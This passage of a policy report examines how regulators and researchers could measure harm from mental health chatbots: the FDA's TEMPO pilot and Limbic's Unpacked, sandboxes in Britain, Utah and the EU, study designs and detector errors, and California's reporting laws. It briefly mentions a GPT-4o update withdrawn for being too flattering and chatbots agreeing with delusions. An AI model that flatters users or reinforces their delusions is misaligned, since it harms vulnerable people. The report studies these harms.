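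The concession covers only care under ACCESS, a payment model that Medicare is testing. Medicare is the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Under ACCESS, it makes recurring payments for managing a patient's condition, which depend on measurable improvement. A maker that offers the same device for the same purpose to anyone outside ACCESS still needs authorisation.

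The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* requires makers to be based in the United States and patients to use the device alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The device must not present a potential for serious risk to patients' health, safety or welfare. The FDA expects to pick up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas, one of which is depression and anxiety. The FDA (2026) announced the first participant, the glucose-monitor company Dexcom, on 22 July. Three more had joined by 21 August, two of which make mental health products.

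TEMPO's condition about serious risk is worded almost the same as the test for whether a study needs an IDE application, so makers that would have to apply for an IDE are unlikely to get into the pilot. The pilot mainly gives participants permission to sell their devices, which sponsors of ordinary investigational studies don't have. Participants may also be exempt from the consent and ethics review required even for low-risk device studies, if the FDA agrees.

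In return, the FDA expects the company to collect data on the device's performance and use them to apply for authorisation. The company proposes its own target group, performance goals, statistical analysis and schedule for reporting adverse events, such as every six months in the FDA's example. FDA staff can challenge these proposals during selection and in short, intensive discussions with each participant. They have also warned participants that being in the pilot does not predict authorisation.

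### Unpacked and SonderMind's app

Limbic's entry in the pilot, Unpacked, is an AI voice agent that delivers CBT by telephone. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes scheduled 20-minute sessions that work on a landline or flip phone. Limbic set up its own medical group to become a Medicare provider, and it waives the patient's share of the cost. Its clinicians review each patient's progress and sessions, receive safety alerts in real time, and can adjust the treatment or take over.

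Patients can also call for a check-in at any hour, according to Innolitics. An overnight alert protects a patient only if a clinician is on duty to read it, so overnight staffing matters as much as the software.

Innolitics considers Unpacked the first generative-AI device to do substantial clinical work on the US market with the FDA's explicit knowledge. The FDA had already cleared UpDoc, whose voice agent talks to patients, in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol for the clinical decisions. If that description is right, The Medical Futurist's report that no authorised device used a language model was mistaken or relied on a narrower definition.

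The other mental health entrant is a smartphone app from SonderMind, a Denver company. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* describes it as an app for adults aged 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety, who use it alongside therapy or medication. MedTech Dive reports that SonderMind excludes people with suicidality, manic episodes, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. SonderMind has published much less than Limbic about how it tested its product.

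Limbic excludes people with suicidal ideation, psychotic disorders, dementia, or eating disorders, and people over 80 with signs of frailty. Patients must also speak English. Most of these exclusions are sensible for a new treatment by telephone, but they remove almost everyone in whom researchers fear the worst harms, including people prone to delusions that a chatbot might encourage.

### Limbic's trial of therapeutic skill

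The best public evidence behind Unpacked is a trial that Rollwage and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. According to Innolitics's description of the design, Limbic's researchers recruited 227 people with concerns such as low mood, worry or low self-confidence, none of whom reported being at risk of harming themselves. Each person had one live, unscripted session with a randomly assigned partner: a licensed CBT therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model inside Limbic's system of checks.

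Twenty-two clinicians with CBT training read anonymised transcripts without knowing whether a human or an AI had led each session. They scored each transcript on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to assess human therapists and which rates each item from 0 to 6. Sessions with Limbic's system averaged 4.5, against 3.2 for the unassisted models. About three-quarters of the AI-led sessions scored higher than 90% of the human-led sessions. The clinicians also compared sessions directly on seven criteria, one of which was whether they would let the agent treat people in their care, and favoured Limbic's system on every one.

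The researchers also swapped the underlying model, using versions of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. The models differed in quality on their own but scored about the same inside Limbic's system. This matters for regulation because developers often replace their models, and a device maker can't control when.

The trial is good evidence that software can conduct a competent CBT session, but the raters judged technique. A session can follow the method well and still leave the person feeling worse, and a transcript doesn't show how they felt a week later. One session is also too short for dependence to develop or for repeated agreement to strengthen a delusion. If the researchers split the 227 people evenly, about 75 spoke to each kind of partner. By the rule of three, even if none of those 75 came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 4%.

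The software that screens Unpacked's patients for signs of suicidal thoughts or abuse of others has a published F1 score of 0.69 on a set of 2,626 messages. If precision and recall were equal, it would miss 31 of every 100 risky messages. Clinicians who review the sessions afterwards may catch what the software misses, though perhaps hours later.

Limbic also analysed 19,674 conversations with 8,920 users, most of whom used its North American well-being app. That is far more people than any trial of a therapy chatbot has enrolled. But Limbic had a language model score the conversations for therapeutic skill, after checking the model's scores against the clinicians' scores for 128 of them. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a dangerous reply, a random sample of 128 would have about a 12% chance of including one. The analysis also did not follow up the users' health.

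### What the pilot can and can't detect

Patients who join Unpacked without suicidal thoughts may develop them later. About 4% of participants in Rejoyn's trial reported suicidality despite the screening. If Unpacked treats 2,000 patients and the same share become suicidal, Limbic's clinicians would see about 80 cases. They could count how many the software flagged, how many it missed, and how quickly someone called the patient. No maker has published those figures for a chatbot in routine care.

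The clinicians could not tell how many of the 80 patients became suicidal because of Unpacked. If they found 100 cases, the voice agent might have made some patients worse. But the higher count could also arise because Medicare patients are older than Rejoyn's participants, the oldest of whom was 64, or because Limbic's staff ask about suicide differently. Only a comparison group could distinguish between these explanations, and the FDA's published terms for TEMPO don't require one.

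Limbic could create a control group without refusing anyone treatment by using the stepped-wedge design that Arean described to the FDA's advisers, in which patients start treatment in random order. To detect a rise in suicidality from 4% to 6%, the study would need about 1,860 people in each group. Fierce Healthcare reports that the pilot could reach 34 million Medicare beneficiaries, so finding about 3,700 participants is plausible. The obstacle is probably that Limbic earns nothing from patients on a waiting list.

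Even a randomised version would produce no evidence about the people both makers exclude. Patients with psychosis can't use Unpacked or SonderMind's app, but they can still open ChatGPT. The pilot won't include teenagers either. As in the Therabot trial, clinicians will step in before anyone can learn what the software would have done next. Unpacked's record will therefore show how safe an AI voice is for screened older adults under supervision, which is a fair test of Limbic's product but poor evidence about unsupervised chatbots.

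### More uncertainty before sale, more monitoring after

TEMPO is a small trial of an idea that the FDA is considering for all generative-AI devices. In its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, the agency asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker does more monitoring after sale. This is one of 26 questions on which the FDA took comments until 19 October. The agency has left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

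Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes how the FDA would place each function of a device on a grid, by how independently it acts and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low, and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department would rank high. A maker could not lower the ranking by adding "talk to your doctor". The FDA would also judge whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling someone what to do.

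Evidence requirements would rise with a device's place on the grid. Innolitics puts Unpacked among functions that act under a clinician's supervision, with limited consequences, but thinks the consequences might rank as moderate if Unpacked didn't exclude high-risk patients. Excluding them could reduce the danger to patients and the evidence the maker must provide. Innolitics recommends starting with low-risk patients, or even with a wellness product, and expanding later. That is a reasonable way to develop a treatment as long as the FDA asks for new evidence at each expansion, because data on people with mild depression can't show how a chatbot behaves with someone who hears voices.

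Before sale, a maker would run the finished product through simulated tests that check, among other things, how quickly it recognises an emergency in a developing conversation and whether it resists emotional manipulation. Sending everyone to hospital would also count as a failure. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, though the FDA might not always want a prospective study with patients for this step. After sale, it would repeat the simulated tests, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether other software could do some of the supervising. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that independent organisations might run part of the testing or maintain the test data.

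Accepting a smaller study before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards makes more sense for some harms than others. For rare harms, a regulator loses very little by asking for a smaller study, because an ordinary trial would miss them anyway and monitoring after sale is the only realistic way to find them. But an ordinary randomised trial can detect dependence, loneliness and worsening symptoms, while monitoring without a comparison group can't, because it records that users are lonely without showing what made them lonely.

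Reviewing samples of conversations is also a slow way to find rare faults. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation in 10,000, and clinicians read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a month. Their chance of finding an example is about 10% in the first month and about 70% over a year. If the chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a month, about 120 of them will have included a dangerous reply by the end of that year. Software that flags suspicious conversations for the clinicians would speed this up, but only for the kinds of fault its designers thought of.

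Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA has offered a similar exchange before. Its guidance on weighing benefits and risks allows data collected after sale to settle some questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use it. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers. Innolitics, which supports the exchange, expects the FDA to require monitoring routinely but doesn't know how the agency would enforce it. If a maker's monitoring was poor, the FDA would have to act against a product patients were already using.

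None of this would apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not help determine whether a given function is a device. Formal policy may also be years away, since the FDA's main guidance on AI in devices came several years after its 2019 discussion paper.

### What commenters told the FDA

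The FDA had received more than 500 comments by late October, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Much of the disagreement is about who should carry the burden of proof.

Innolitics makes the strongest case for collecting evidence after a product is sold instead of before. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of the software on one group of people, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a company, while monitoring covers the product people use and continues through every update. The point about updates is persuasive. But Innolitics is paid to help companies through FDA review, and its claim that this shift gives the agency more evidence holds only if makers measure patients' health as well as the quality of replies.

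The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that the grid could lead makers to design their products around its boundaries instead of the actual risk, if a small change in how they describe a device leads to a much heavier burden. Something similar already happens with wellness claims, where a company can stay outside the device rules by not naming a disease. The Chamber wants evidence requirements to rise gradually with risk, and clear criteria so that makers of similar products get the same treatment.

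ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine companies, asks the FDA to compare AI with the care that a patient would realistically get (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). In a rural area, that may be a wait of several months or no care at all. The group is right that patients often have no attentive doctor nearby. For depression, though, the realistic alternative to a therapy chatbot is increasingly a free general-purpose chatbot, and a therapy chatbot that does better than no care might still do no better than the free one, or worse. ATA Action also wants joint federal and state sandboxes.

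Groups that represent doctors and hospitals want developers to be held accountable for the safety and performance of these devices because they think developers are best placed to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). That is fair for the software, but the clinic often knows what happened to the patient when the developer doesn't, so a scheme that collects data only from developers would miss many outcomes.

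An earlier FDA request for comments on monitoring AI devices in use produced the same division. *MedTech Dive* reports that patients wanted stronger reporting, while device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules. In *MedTech Dive*'s coverage of the new paper, Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, says the FDA may rely heavily on companies to provide updates.

### Britain's AI Airlock

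The MHRA started the AI Airlock in 2024 for makers of AI medical devices who face a regulatory question with no clear answer. The maker works through the question with regulators and health service staff, in simulations or with real data, but still needs the usual certification before it can sell the product. The pilot took a handful of products, such as software that helps write radiology reports. The MHRA's published reports on the pilot discuss how to explain an AI's output to a clinician, how to handle invented content, and how to monitor a product after sale, but they aren't studies of harm to patients.

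The MHRA announced a separate Airlock for mental health in November 2026, which is too new to have findings. It could help work out what evidence a chatbot on the border between well-being and treatment needs, the problem Slingshot complained of when it withdrew Ash. It would produce evidence about harm only if participants followed real users for months, which the earlier Airlock was not designed to do.

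### Utah's agreements and chatbot law

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it sign regulatory mitigation agreements, which reduce the penalties a company faces under state law while it tests a product within set limits. The office chose mental health as its first subject, and one of its first agreements was with ElizaChat, which makes a chatbot that schools can offer to teenagers. If the chatbot broke a state rule, the company would get time to fix the problem before the state penalised it.

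Utah's scheme includes teenagers, whom TEMPO leaves out. But Utah can't waive federal law, so a chatbot that meets the FDA's definition of a device is still a device under any agreement with the state. No results on the health of ElizaChat's teenage users appear to be public.

A 2025 Utah law on mental health chatbots may produce more safety evidence than the agreements. It requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and restricts the sale and sharing of users' health information. It also gives companies a defence against a charge of practising therapy without a licence. To use the defence, a company must write and follow a policy that involves licensed therapists in developing the chatbot, and must test the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards. The tests must show that the chatbot poses no greater risk to users than therapy with a licensed therapist would.

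Read strictly, that standard requires a comparison no company has made. Limbic compared its software with human therapists on skill, over one session, among people at low risk. To compare risk, a company would need to know how often patients get worse over weeks or months with the software and with a therapist. But a company can probably satisfy the law with far weaker tests, since the legislature didn't specify a method or require companies to publish their results.

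### The EU's AI sandboxes

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2026. A company agrees a testing plan with the national authority. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it will not be fined under the Act for breaches during the test, but it is still liable for any harm it causes. The device rules still apply.

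The Act helps researchers in one way. Inside a sandbox, a company may reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose if it is developing AI for certain public interests, including the prevention and treatment of disease. It must keep the data in an isolated environment and delete them afterwards. A company could perhaps use this provision to check old conversations for missed crises, under the authority's supervision.

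Companies with many duties under the AI Act, such as makers of AI devices in class IIa and above, have the most to gain from a sandbox. A company with a companion chatbot has few duties, so it has little reason to enter. At the end of a test, the authority writes a report on what it learned, but it can publish the report only if the company agrees. Spain, which started its sandbox early, has published guides to help companies comply. No EU sandbox appears to have published findings about harm from mental health chatbots.

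### Who sets the limits and who sees the data

| Scheme | What officials relax | Who is left out | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPO | Device authorisation, and possibly IDE, consent and ethics rules | Products with a potential for serious risk; in practice, suicidal and psychotic patients | Average outcomes for each provider; a summary if the FDA authorises the device |
| AI Airlock | Nothing; participants get advice and supervised testing | Products that aren't devices | Reports on methods |
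| Utah's agreements | Penalties under state law | Depends on each agreement | The existence and terms of agreements |
| EU AI sandboxes | Fines under the AI Act | Depends on each plan | Annual reports by authorities; a report on each product only if the company agrees |

Critics of such schemes say that companies set their own limits, which is partly true in TEMPO. Limbic proposes the patients, the goals and the analysis, and the clinicians who decide whether to report a problem as an adverse event work for Limbic's medical group. But the FDA can refuse a plan, and Limbic submitted more than 100 pages of documents to join. Because Medicare pays providers more when patients improve, they have a reason to measure symptoms carefully, but also to prefer patients who were likely to recover anyway.

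Public access to the safety evidence is the harder problem. Medicare will publish each provider's outcomes, adjusted for how ill its patients were, which is more than any maker of a wellness chatbot has to disclose. But an average can hide harm. If 950 patients improve by 6 points on a depression questionnaire and 50 get worse by 6, the average improvement is still 5.4 points. Adverse event reports go to the FDA, but the pilot's terms don't commit the agency to publishing them.

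If Unpacked does well, Limbic will apply for authorisation and the FDA will publish a summary of the evidence. If it does badly, Limbic may withdraw without applying. The FDA doesn't normally disclose even failed applications, so the public would learn least from the pilot when it had revealed the most harm. The FDA could probably prevent this without a new law, because TEMPO participants are asking it not to enforce the authorisation rules. It could agree on condition that each company publishes its counts of patients, adverse events and missed crises every six months, whatever happens to the product.

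## Can observational studies measure harm without device status?

An observational study records what people do and what happens to them without assigning anyone to a product. If the product is not a medical device, researchers don't need FDA permission, and they can include the suicidal and psychotic people whom Limbic and SonderMind turn away. Such studies could measure sudden harms that send people to hospital, such as psychotic episodes, better than any trial a company is likely to run. They are much worse at measuring loneliness and dependence, and they need data that companies mostly don't share.

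### Why heavy users look worse

Distressed people seek out chatbots, so heavy use and poor mental health would be correlated even if chatbots had no effect. Epidemiologists call this confounding, where a third factor (here, distress) influences both use and outcome.

Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 adults are depressed, and that 40% of the depressed people use a companion chatbot, compared with 10% of the others. Over a year, 5% of the depressed people and 0.5% of the others have a suicidal crisis. The chatbot has no effect on either rate. The 13,000 users then have 245 crises (1.9%), and the 87,000 non-users have 705 (0.8%). A researcher who compared users with non-users without accounting for depression would wrongly conclude that the chatbot more than doubled the risk.

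If the researcher compared depressed users only with depressed non-users, the difference would disappear. But this comparison requires knowing who is depressed, and many people who confide in a chatbot have never told a doctor.

Loneliness and chatbot use can also increase each other, as Dohnány and colleagues theorize. They note that a subset of the most isolated participants drove the link between heavy use and loneliness in the research by OpenAI and MIT. Researchers who adjust for loneliness in week four remove from their estimate any harm the chatbot did in weeks one to three, but without that adjustment they blame the chatbot for loneliness that came first. Statisticians have methods for separating these effects, but the methods require measuring loneliness every few weeks, not just at the start.

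### A cohort study that imitates a trial

A cohort study follows groups of people over time. In a target trial emulation, the researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would run if they could, and then copy it as closely as they can with existing data. To find out whether companion chatbots cause psychiatric emergencies, they might proceed like this:

1. Set the entry rules. The study takes adults aged 18 to 30 who have never used a companion chatbot and have had no psychiatric emergency in the past year.
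2. Choose a comparison. Some of these adults download a companion chatbot in a given month, and others download a different app that people use when they are bored or lonely, such as an online game.
3. Start the clock for both groups on the day of the download.
4. Make the groups comparable. The researchers give more weight to some people and less to others until the groups match on age, income, past diagnoses, prescriptions and loneliness.
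5. Count the emergencies over the following year among everyone who started, including those who deleted the app after a week.

The third step prevents a common error. Many studies compare "regular users" with everyone else, but count someone as a regular user only after, say, six months of use. A person who goes into hospital in the second month and never opens the app again doesn't count as a regular user, so the product looks safer than it is.

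Comparing users of different apps works only if researchers have measured everything that matters about who chooses which app. They haven't if people download a companion chatbot the week after a breakup, because the breakup won't be in their medical records. Researchers can check for this kind of problem by counting an outcome that a chatbot can't plausibly cause, such as appendicitis. If companion users have more of that too, the groups probably still differ in ways the researchers haven't accounted for.

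Researchers can also ask how strong a missing factor would have to be. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, answers this for a risk ratio RR, the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If companion users have twice the comparison group's risk of an emergency, E is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. An unmeasured factor could explain away the whole result if it were 3.4 times as common among companion users and multiplied the risk of an emergency by 3.4, but not if it were weaker on both counts.

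The two numbers can trade off against each other, so a factor that multiplies the risk by ten needs to be only 2.25 times as common among users. In the invented population above, depression multiplied the risk by ten and was about 4.5 times as common among users, which is more than enough. A study that had already adjusted for recorded depression would be in a better position, because the missing factor would have to be that strong among people with the same medical history. An untreated episode that no doctor has recorded might be strong enough, but a recent breakup might not.

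### Comparing people with themselves

A self-controlled case series uses only people who have had the harm in question and avoids comparing them with one another. Statisticians developed it in the 1990s to study side effects of vaccines.

Suppose 200 people each had one psychotic episode during a year, and their chat histories show that each had six weeks of very heavy use. If chatbots had nothing to do with the episodes, about 23 of the 200 episodes should fall in heavy-use weeks by chance (200 × 6 ÷ 52). If 40 do, the weekly rate during heavy use is about 1.9 times the rate in the rest of the year.

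Genes, childhood, personality and a long-standing diagnosis can't explain that difference, because they are the same for each person in both periods. The researchers also don't need data on the millions of users who stayed well.

The design assumes that no other risk factor changes at the same time as chatbot use. Mania could most obviously violate this assumption, since someone entering a manic episode sleeps less, talks more and has many ideas, and may spend the night typing to a chatbot because they are already ill. The researchers could check for this by looking at other late-night activity on the same phone. If weeks of heavy video watching predict an episode just as strongly, the chatbot is probably not the cause.

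The episode must also not affect later chatbot use. A hospital may take a patient's phone away, or a patient may start confiding in a chatbot after going home, and either would distort the comparison unless researchers excluded the weeks around the admission. The standard version doesn't work for death by suicide, because there is no later period to compare. It also provides no information about someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every day of the year.

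### Before and after a model change

Companies often replace the model behind a chatbot for everyone at once. Users don't choose the date, so researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment. In an interrupted time series, they record the weekly rate of a harm for about a year before the change, estimate the trend and seasonal pattern, and check whether the rate after the change departs from them.

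OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT would be a good case to study, because the company estimated that the update cut unsatisfactory replies about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance by 65% to 80%. If those replies were causing hospital admissions, admissions among users should have fallen afterward.

This method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the update. The assumption fails if something else affects the trend in the same weeks, such as a change in the season, a widely reported suicide, or a wave of new users. A comparison with a chatbot that did not change helps separate the update's effect from these other causes. If weekly crises fall from 50 to 44 per million among ChatGPT users and from 50 to 47 among the other chatbot's users, the update can account for only three of the six fewer crises per million. The method also fails if the company measures the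 harm with its own detector and updates the detector on the same day.

It also needs a lot of people. With a million users and 50 crises a week, a study comparing the six months before a change to ChatGPT with the six months after could reliably detect a fall in crises of at least about 11%. If ChatGPT's replies caused one crisis in 20, even a perfect fix would reduce crises by only 5%, which would take nearly five million users to detect.

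A short-lived change provides less data. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, only a few days after releasing it. The Vanderbilt researchers' count of AI psychosis cases before and after GPT-4o is a crude version of this design, without a trend or a comparison series.

Companies could measure these harms much better than outsiders can. Many release a new model to a random share of users first, so for those weeks, comparing users with and without it is a randomised experiment. Someone would only have to track both groups' health.

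### Donated conversations and health records

In the last design, researchers ask people to donate their conversations and give access to their medical records. ChatGPT users can already download their own history. Software removes names and other identifying details. Clinicians who don't know what happened to each person then rate the conversations, for example on how often the chatbot agreed with a suspicious belief. The researchers compare people who later became ill with similar people who didn't.

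This is the only one of the four designs that can show what the chatbot wrote before someone became ill. It would provide the information that the Danish and American studies of psychiatric notes lacked.

Research on donated conversations assumes that people who donate are like people who don't, at least in how their conversations relate to their health. That could easily be false. Suppose a chatbot does no harm and has 10,000 users, 1,000 of them heavy, with a 1% risk of crisis among both heavy users and the rest. One user in ten agrees to donate, but among heavy users who had a crisis, four in ten agree because they are angry with the company. The donors then include 103 heavy users, of whom 4 had a crisis, and 900 others, of whom 9 did. Heavy use appears to raise the risk almost fourfold, but only because of who chose to donate.

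Relying on volunteers can also make a study underestimate harm. People who died can't volunteer, though their families sometimes can, and people who feel ashamed of a conversation may delete it rather than share it. Researchers can reduce the problem by approaching everyone who attends a clinic instead of advertising for volunteers, and by reporting how many refused.

### What a detector's mistakes do to a study

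Most people in a crisis never reach a hospital, so researchers may want software to find crises in the conversations themselves. Consider a detector that catches 90% of people in crisis (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of people who aren't (its specificity). Run it on a million users, of whom 1 in 1,000 is in crisis:

- It flags 900 of the 1,000 people in crisis.
- It also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 people.
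- Of its 10,890 flags, about 8% are right.

The false flags can hide a real harm. If a new model doubled the number of people in crisis to 2,000, the detector would raise 11,780 flags, only 8% more than before, which would look like a small fluctuation. With a specificity of 99.9%, flags would rise by 47%, still well below the true increase of 100%.

Detector errors can also make heavy chatbot use look harmful when it isn't. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of conversations, someone who has one conversation a week has a 1% chance of a false flag that week, and someone who has 20 has an 18% chance. Heavy users would seem to be in crisis far more often just because they have more conversations that could be wrongly flagged.

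Clinicians can correct for false flags by checking each one. At five minutes per flag, 10,890 flags would take one clinician about 900 hours, or roughly half a year of full-time work. The cost is modest for a large company, but the clinician would also read the private conversations of almost 10,000 people who were never in danger.

### Which harms suit which design

| Suspected harm | Most suitable design | What could still mislead |
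|---|---|---|
| Psychotic or manic episodes | Self-controlled case series | Early illness may cause the heavy use |
| Non-fatal suicidal crises | Before and after a model change | News, seasons, and crises that never reach a hospital |
| Death by suicide | Trial-like cohort of a million or more | Distress that nobody recorded |
| Worsening depression or anxiety | Trial-like cohort with repeated questionnaires | The same, plus people who stop answering |
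| Delayed care | Donated conversations linked to records | Who agrees to donate |
| Dependence and loneliness | A randomised trial, not one of these designs | Trials are short |

Delayed care is the least studied of these harms, and conversations linked to medical records are well suited to studying it. A medical record gives the date of a patient's first appointment for hearing voices, but only the chat history shows that they described the voices to a chatbot eight months earlier and whether it told them to see a doctor. Researchers could compare people who got that advice with people who didn't.

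Suicide is hard to study with any design because it is rare. Rich countries typically record 10 to 15 suicides per 100,000 people a year, so a cohort of a million people would include only 100 to 150 deaths a year, before researchers divided the cohort into groups.

Loneliness and dependence develop slowly and don't appear in medical records, so researchers have to ask people about them. If researchers are already questioning people every month, a randomized trial with a few hundred volunteers would measure chatbots' effects more reliably than a large cohort study.

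### Reports from the public

All of these designs need data on who uses chatbots and what happens to them. The easiest source to open up is Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which already accepts public reports about mental health software. The MHRA has published tip sheets and animations with the NHS on how to report concerns. It also commissioned research on why people don't identify or report harm from these products, according to its November 2025 newsletter.

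*New MHRA resources prompt clarity on use of digital mental health tools* (Law, 2026) cites a Mental Health UK finding that 37% of British adults, about 20 million people, have used chatbots to support their mental health or well-being. If 100 of them submitted Yellow Card reports, the reporting rate would be 1 in 200,000, and nobody could tell from the reports whether the true rate of harm was ten times or a thousand times higher.

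Great Britain tightened its incident-reporting rules for device makers in June 2025, but even clinical trials often fail to report harm. MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) cites a review in which only 26% of trials of digital mental health products reported adverse events in their main results, and the trials were inconsistent about which events were serious or related to the product. When a user of a chatbot attempts suicide, its maker also has to judge whether the event was serious and related to the product.

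Yellow Cards are good for noticing unexpected kinds of harm. Ten similar reports about one chatbot would be a reason to start a self-controlled case series. Yellow Cards can't show how common the harm is or whether the chatbot caused it, and device law doesn't require OpenAI to investigate reports about ChatGPT. The MHRA does not appear to have published any count of reports about chatbots, but it could still do so before its project on mental health software ends in autumn 2028.

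### California's crisis counts

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, goes further than voluntary reporting. From 1 July 2027, it will require operators to send an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post the data online. The law defines a companion chatbot broadly, as any system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, so it may well cover ChatGPT.

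Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the only number in an operator's report is how many times the operator referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The rest of the report describes the operator's procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts.

That number will be very hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have a million users, 1,000 of them in crisis, and refer each flagged user once. The first uses the detector described above, so it reports 10,890 referrals and misses 100 people in crisis. The second uses a detector that catches only half of the people in crisis but rarely flags anyone else (a specificity of 99.9%), so it reports 1,499 referrals and misses 500. Ranking the companies by referrals would make the second look about seven times safer, even though it misses five times as many people in crisis.

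The reports also won't include how many users each company has. The law limits them to the listed information, so a company can't add that number voluntarily. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law doesn't specify which methods are suitable. Because the reports give only one figure a year, researchers also couldn't tell whether a change of model in May made any difference.

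The legislature could fix most of this cheaply by asking for monthly counts, the number of active users, and the detector's sensitivity and specificity on a shared set of test conversations.

A newer California law, SB 1119, concerns children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and it is known as Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. It limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Operators must also determine every user's age or treat everyone as a minor (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Companies that determine ages will know which of their users are teenagers, information that studies of young people badly need. The parental alerts could make the data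 worse, because a teenager who knows about them may stop telling the chatbot anything.

The law requires a yearly risk assessment and an independent audit. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, the audit reports are confidential, but the attorney general will publish an annual report on them from 2028. The law also includes a mechanism for reporting incidents, according to a California State Senate press release. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill also describes a process for qualified researchers to use anonymised, aggregated audit data. Aggregated data might support a before-and-after comparison, but not the three designs that need to follow individuals.

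Other states are considering similar duties. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) recommends that lawmakers require transparency from chatbot companies to build the evidence base and allow independent oversight.

### The FTC's orders

The Federal Trade Commission can make companies hand over information they would not volunteer. In September 2025, it issued orders to seven companies under its 6(b) authority, which lets it run wide-ranging studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had urged the agency to examine how companion chatbots affect young people's social relationships, mental health and well-being.

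Fifteen months later, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings. Its earlier study of social media and video companies began with orders in December 2020 and ended with a report in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would come out in mid-2029, when the models it describes will probably no longer be in use. The agency also can't publish trade secrets, so its reports tend to describe industry practices in general and give few figures for any one company.

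CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* covers subpoenas the agency sent to the two companies in October 2026. These subpoenas seem to be separate from the 2025 study.

The orders could still be useful if they reveal which companies already measure harm, because a company that has told the FTC it tracks emotional dependence every month can't easily tell a researcher that it has no such data.

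### Data access in the European Union

The most promising route for outside researchers is the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties, including giving approved researchers access to internal data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Act. The Commission gave the services it designated four months to comply (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026), so the duties apply to OpenAI from January 2027. No researcher has yet obtained ChatGPT data this way.

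A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The project must help to detect or understand "systemic risks", which include serious negative effects on public health, minors and people's mental well-being. A study of whether ChatGPT reinforces delusions fits that description well.

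It is less certain whether the duty covers the conversations in which people confide in ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine because its search function had 159.1 million users. People who confide in ChatGPT usually aren't searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not decided whether to do so. If it decides against this, researchers could study how ChatGPT answers a search for "am I bipolar?" but not the three-hour conversation that follows.

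The Act also lets a wider group of researchers collect whatever is publicly accessible on a service. This has helped researchers study social media posts, but it will add little here because it does not cover private conversations with a chatbot.

The Act lets OpenAI ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The process is new even for the older platforms. Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable* describes a meeting the Commission held with companies to support the first requests. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, is already using the same provision to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites, so there will soon be a precedent for AI products.

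The size threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU leaves out the products that people get most attached to. Character.AI has only about 12 million monthly users worldwide, but its customers typically spend two hours a day on it, according to a US government court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

### Who owns the conversations

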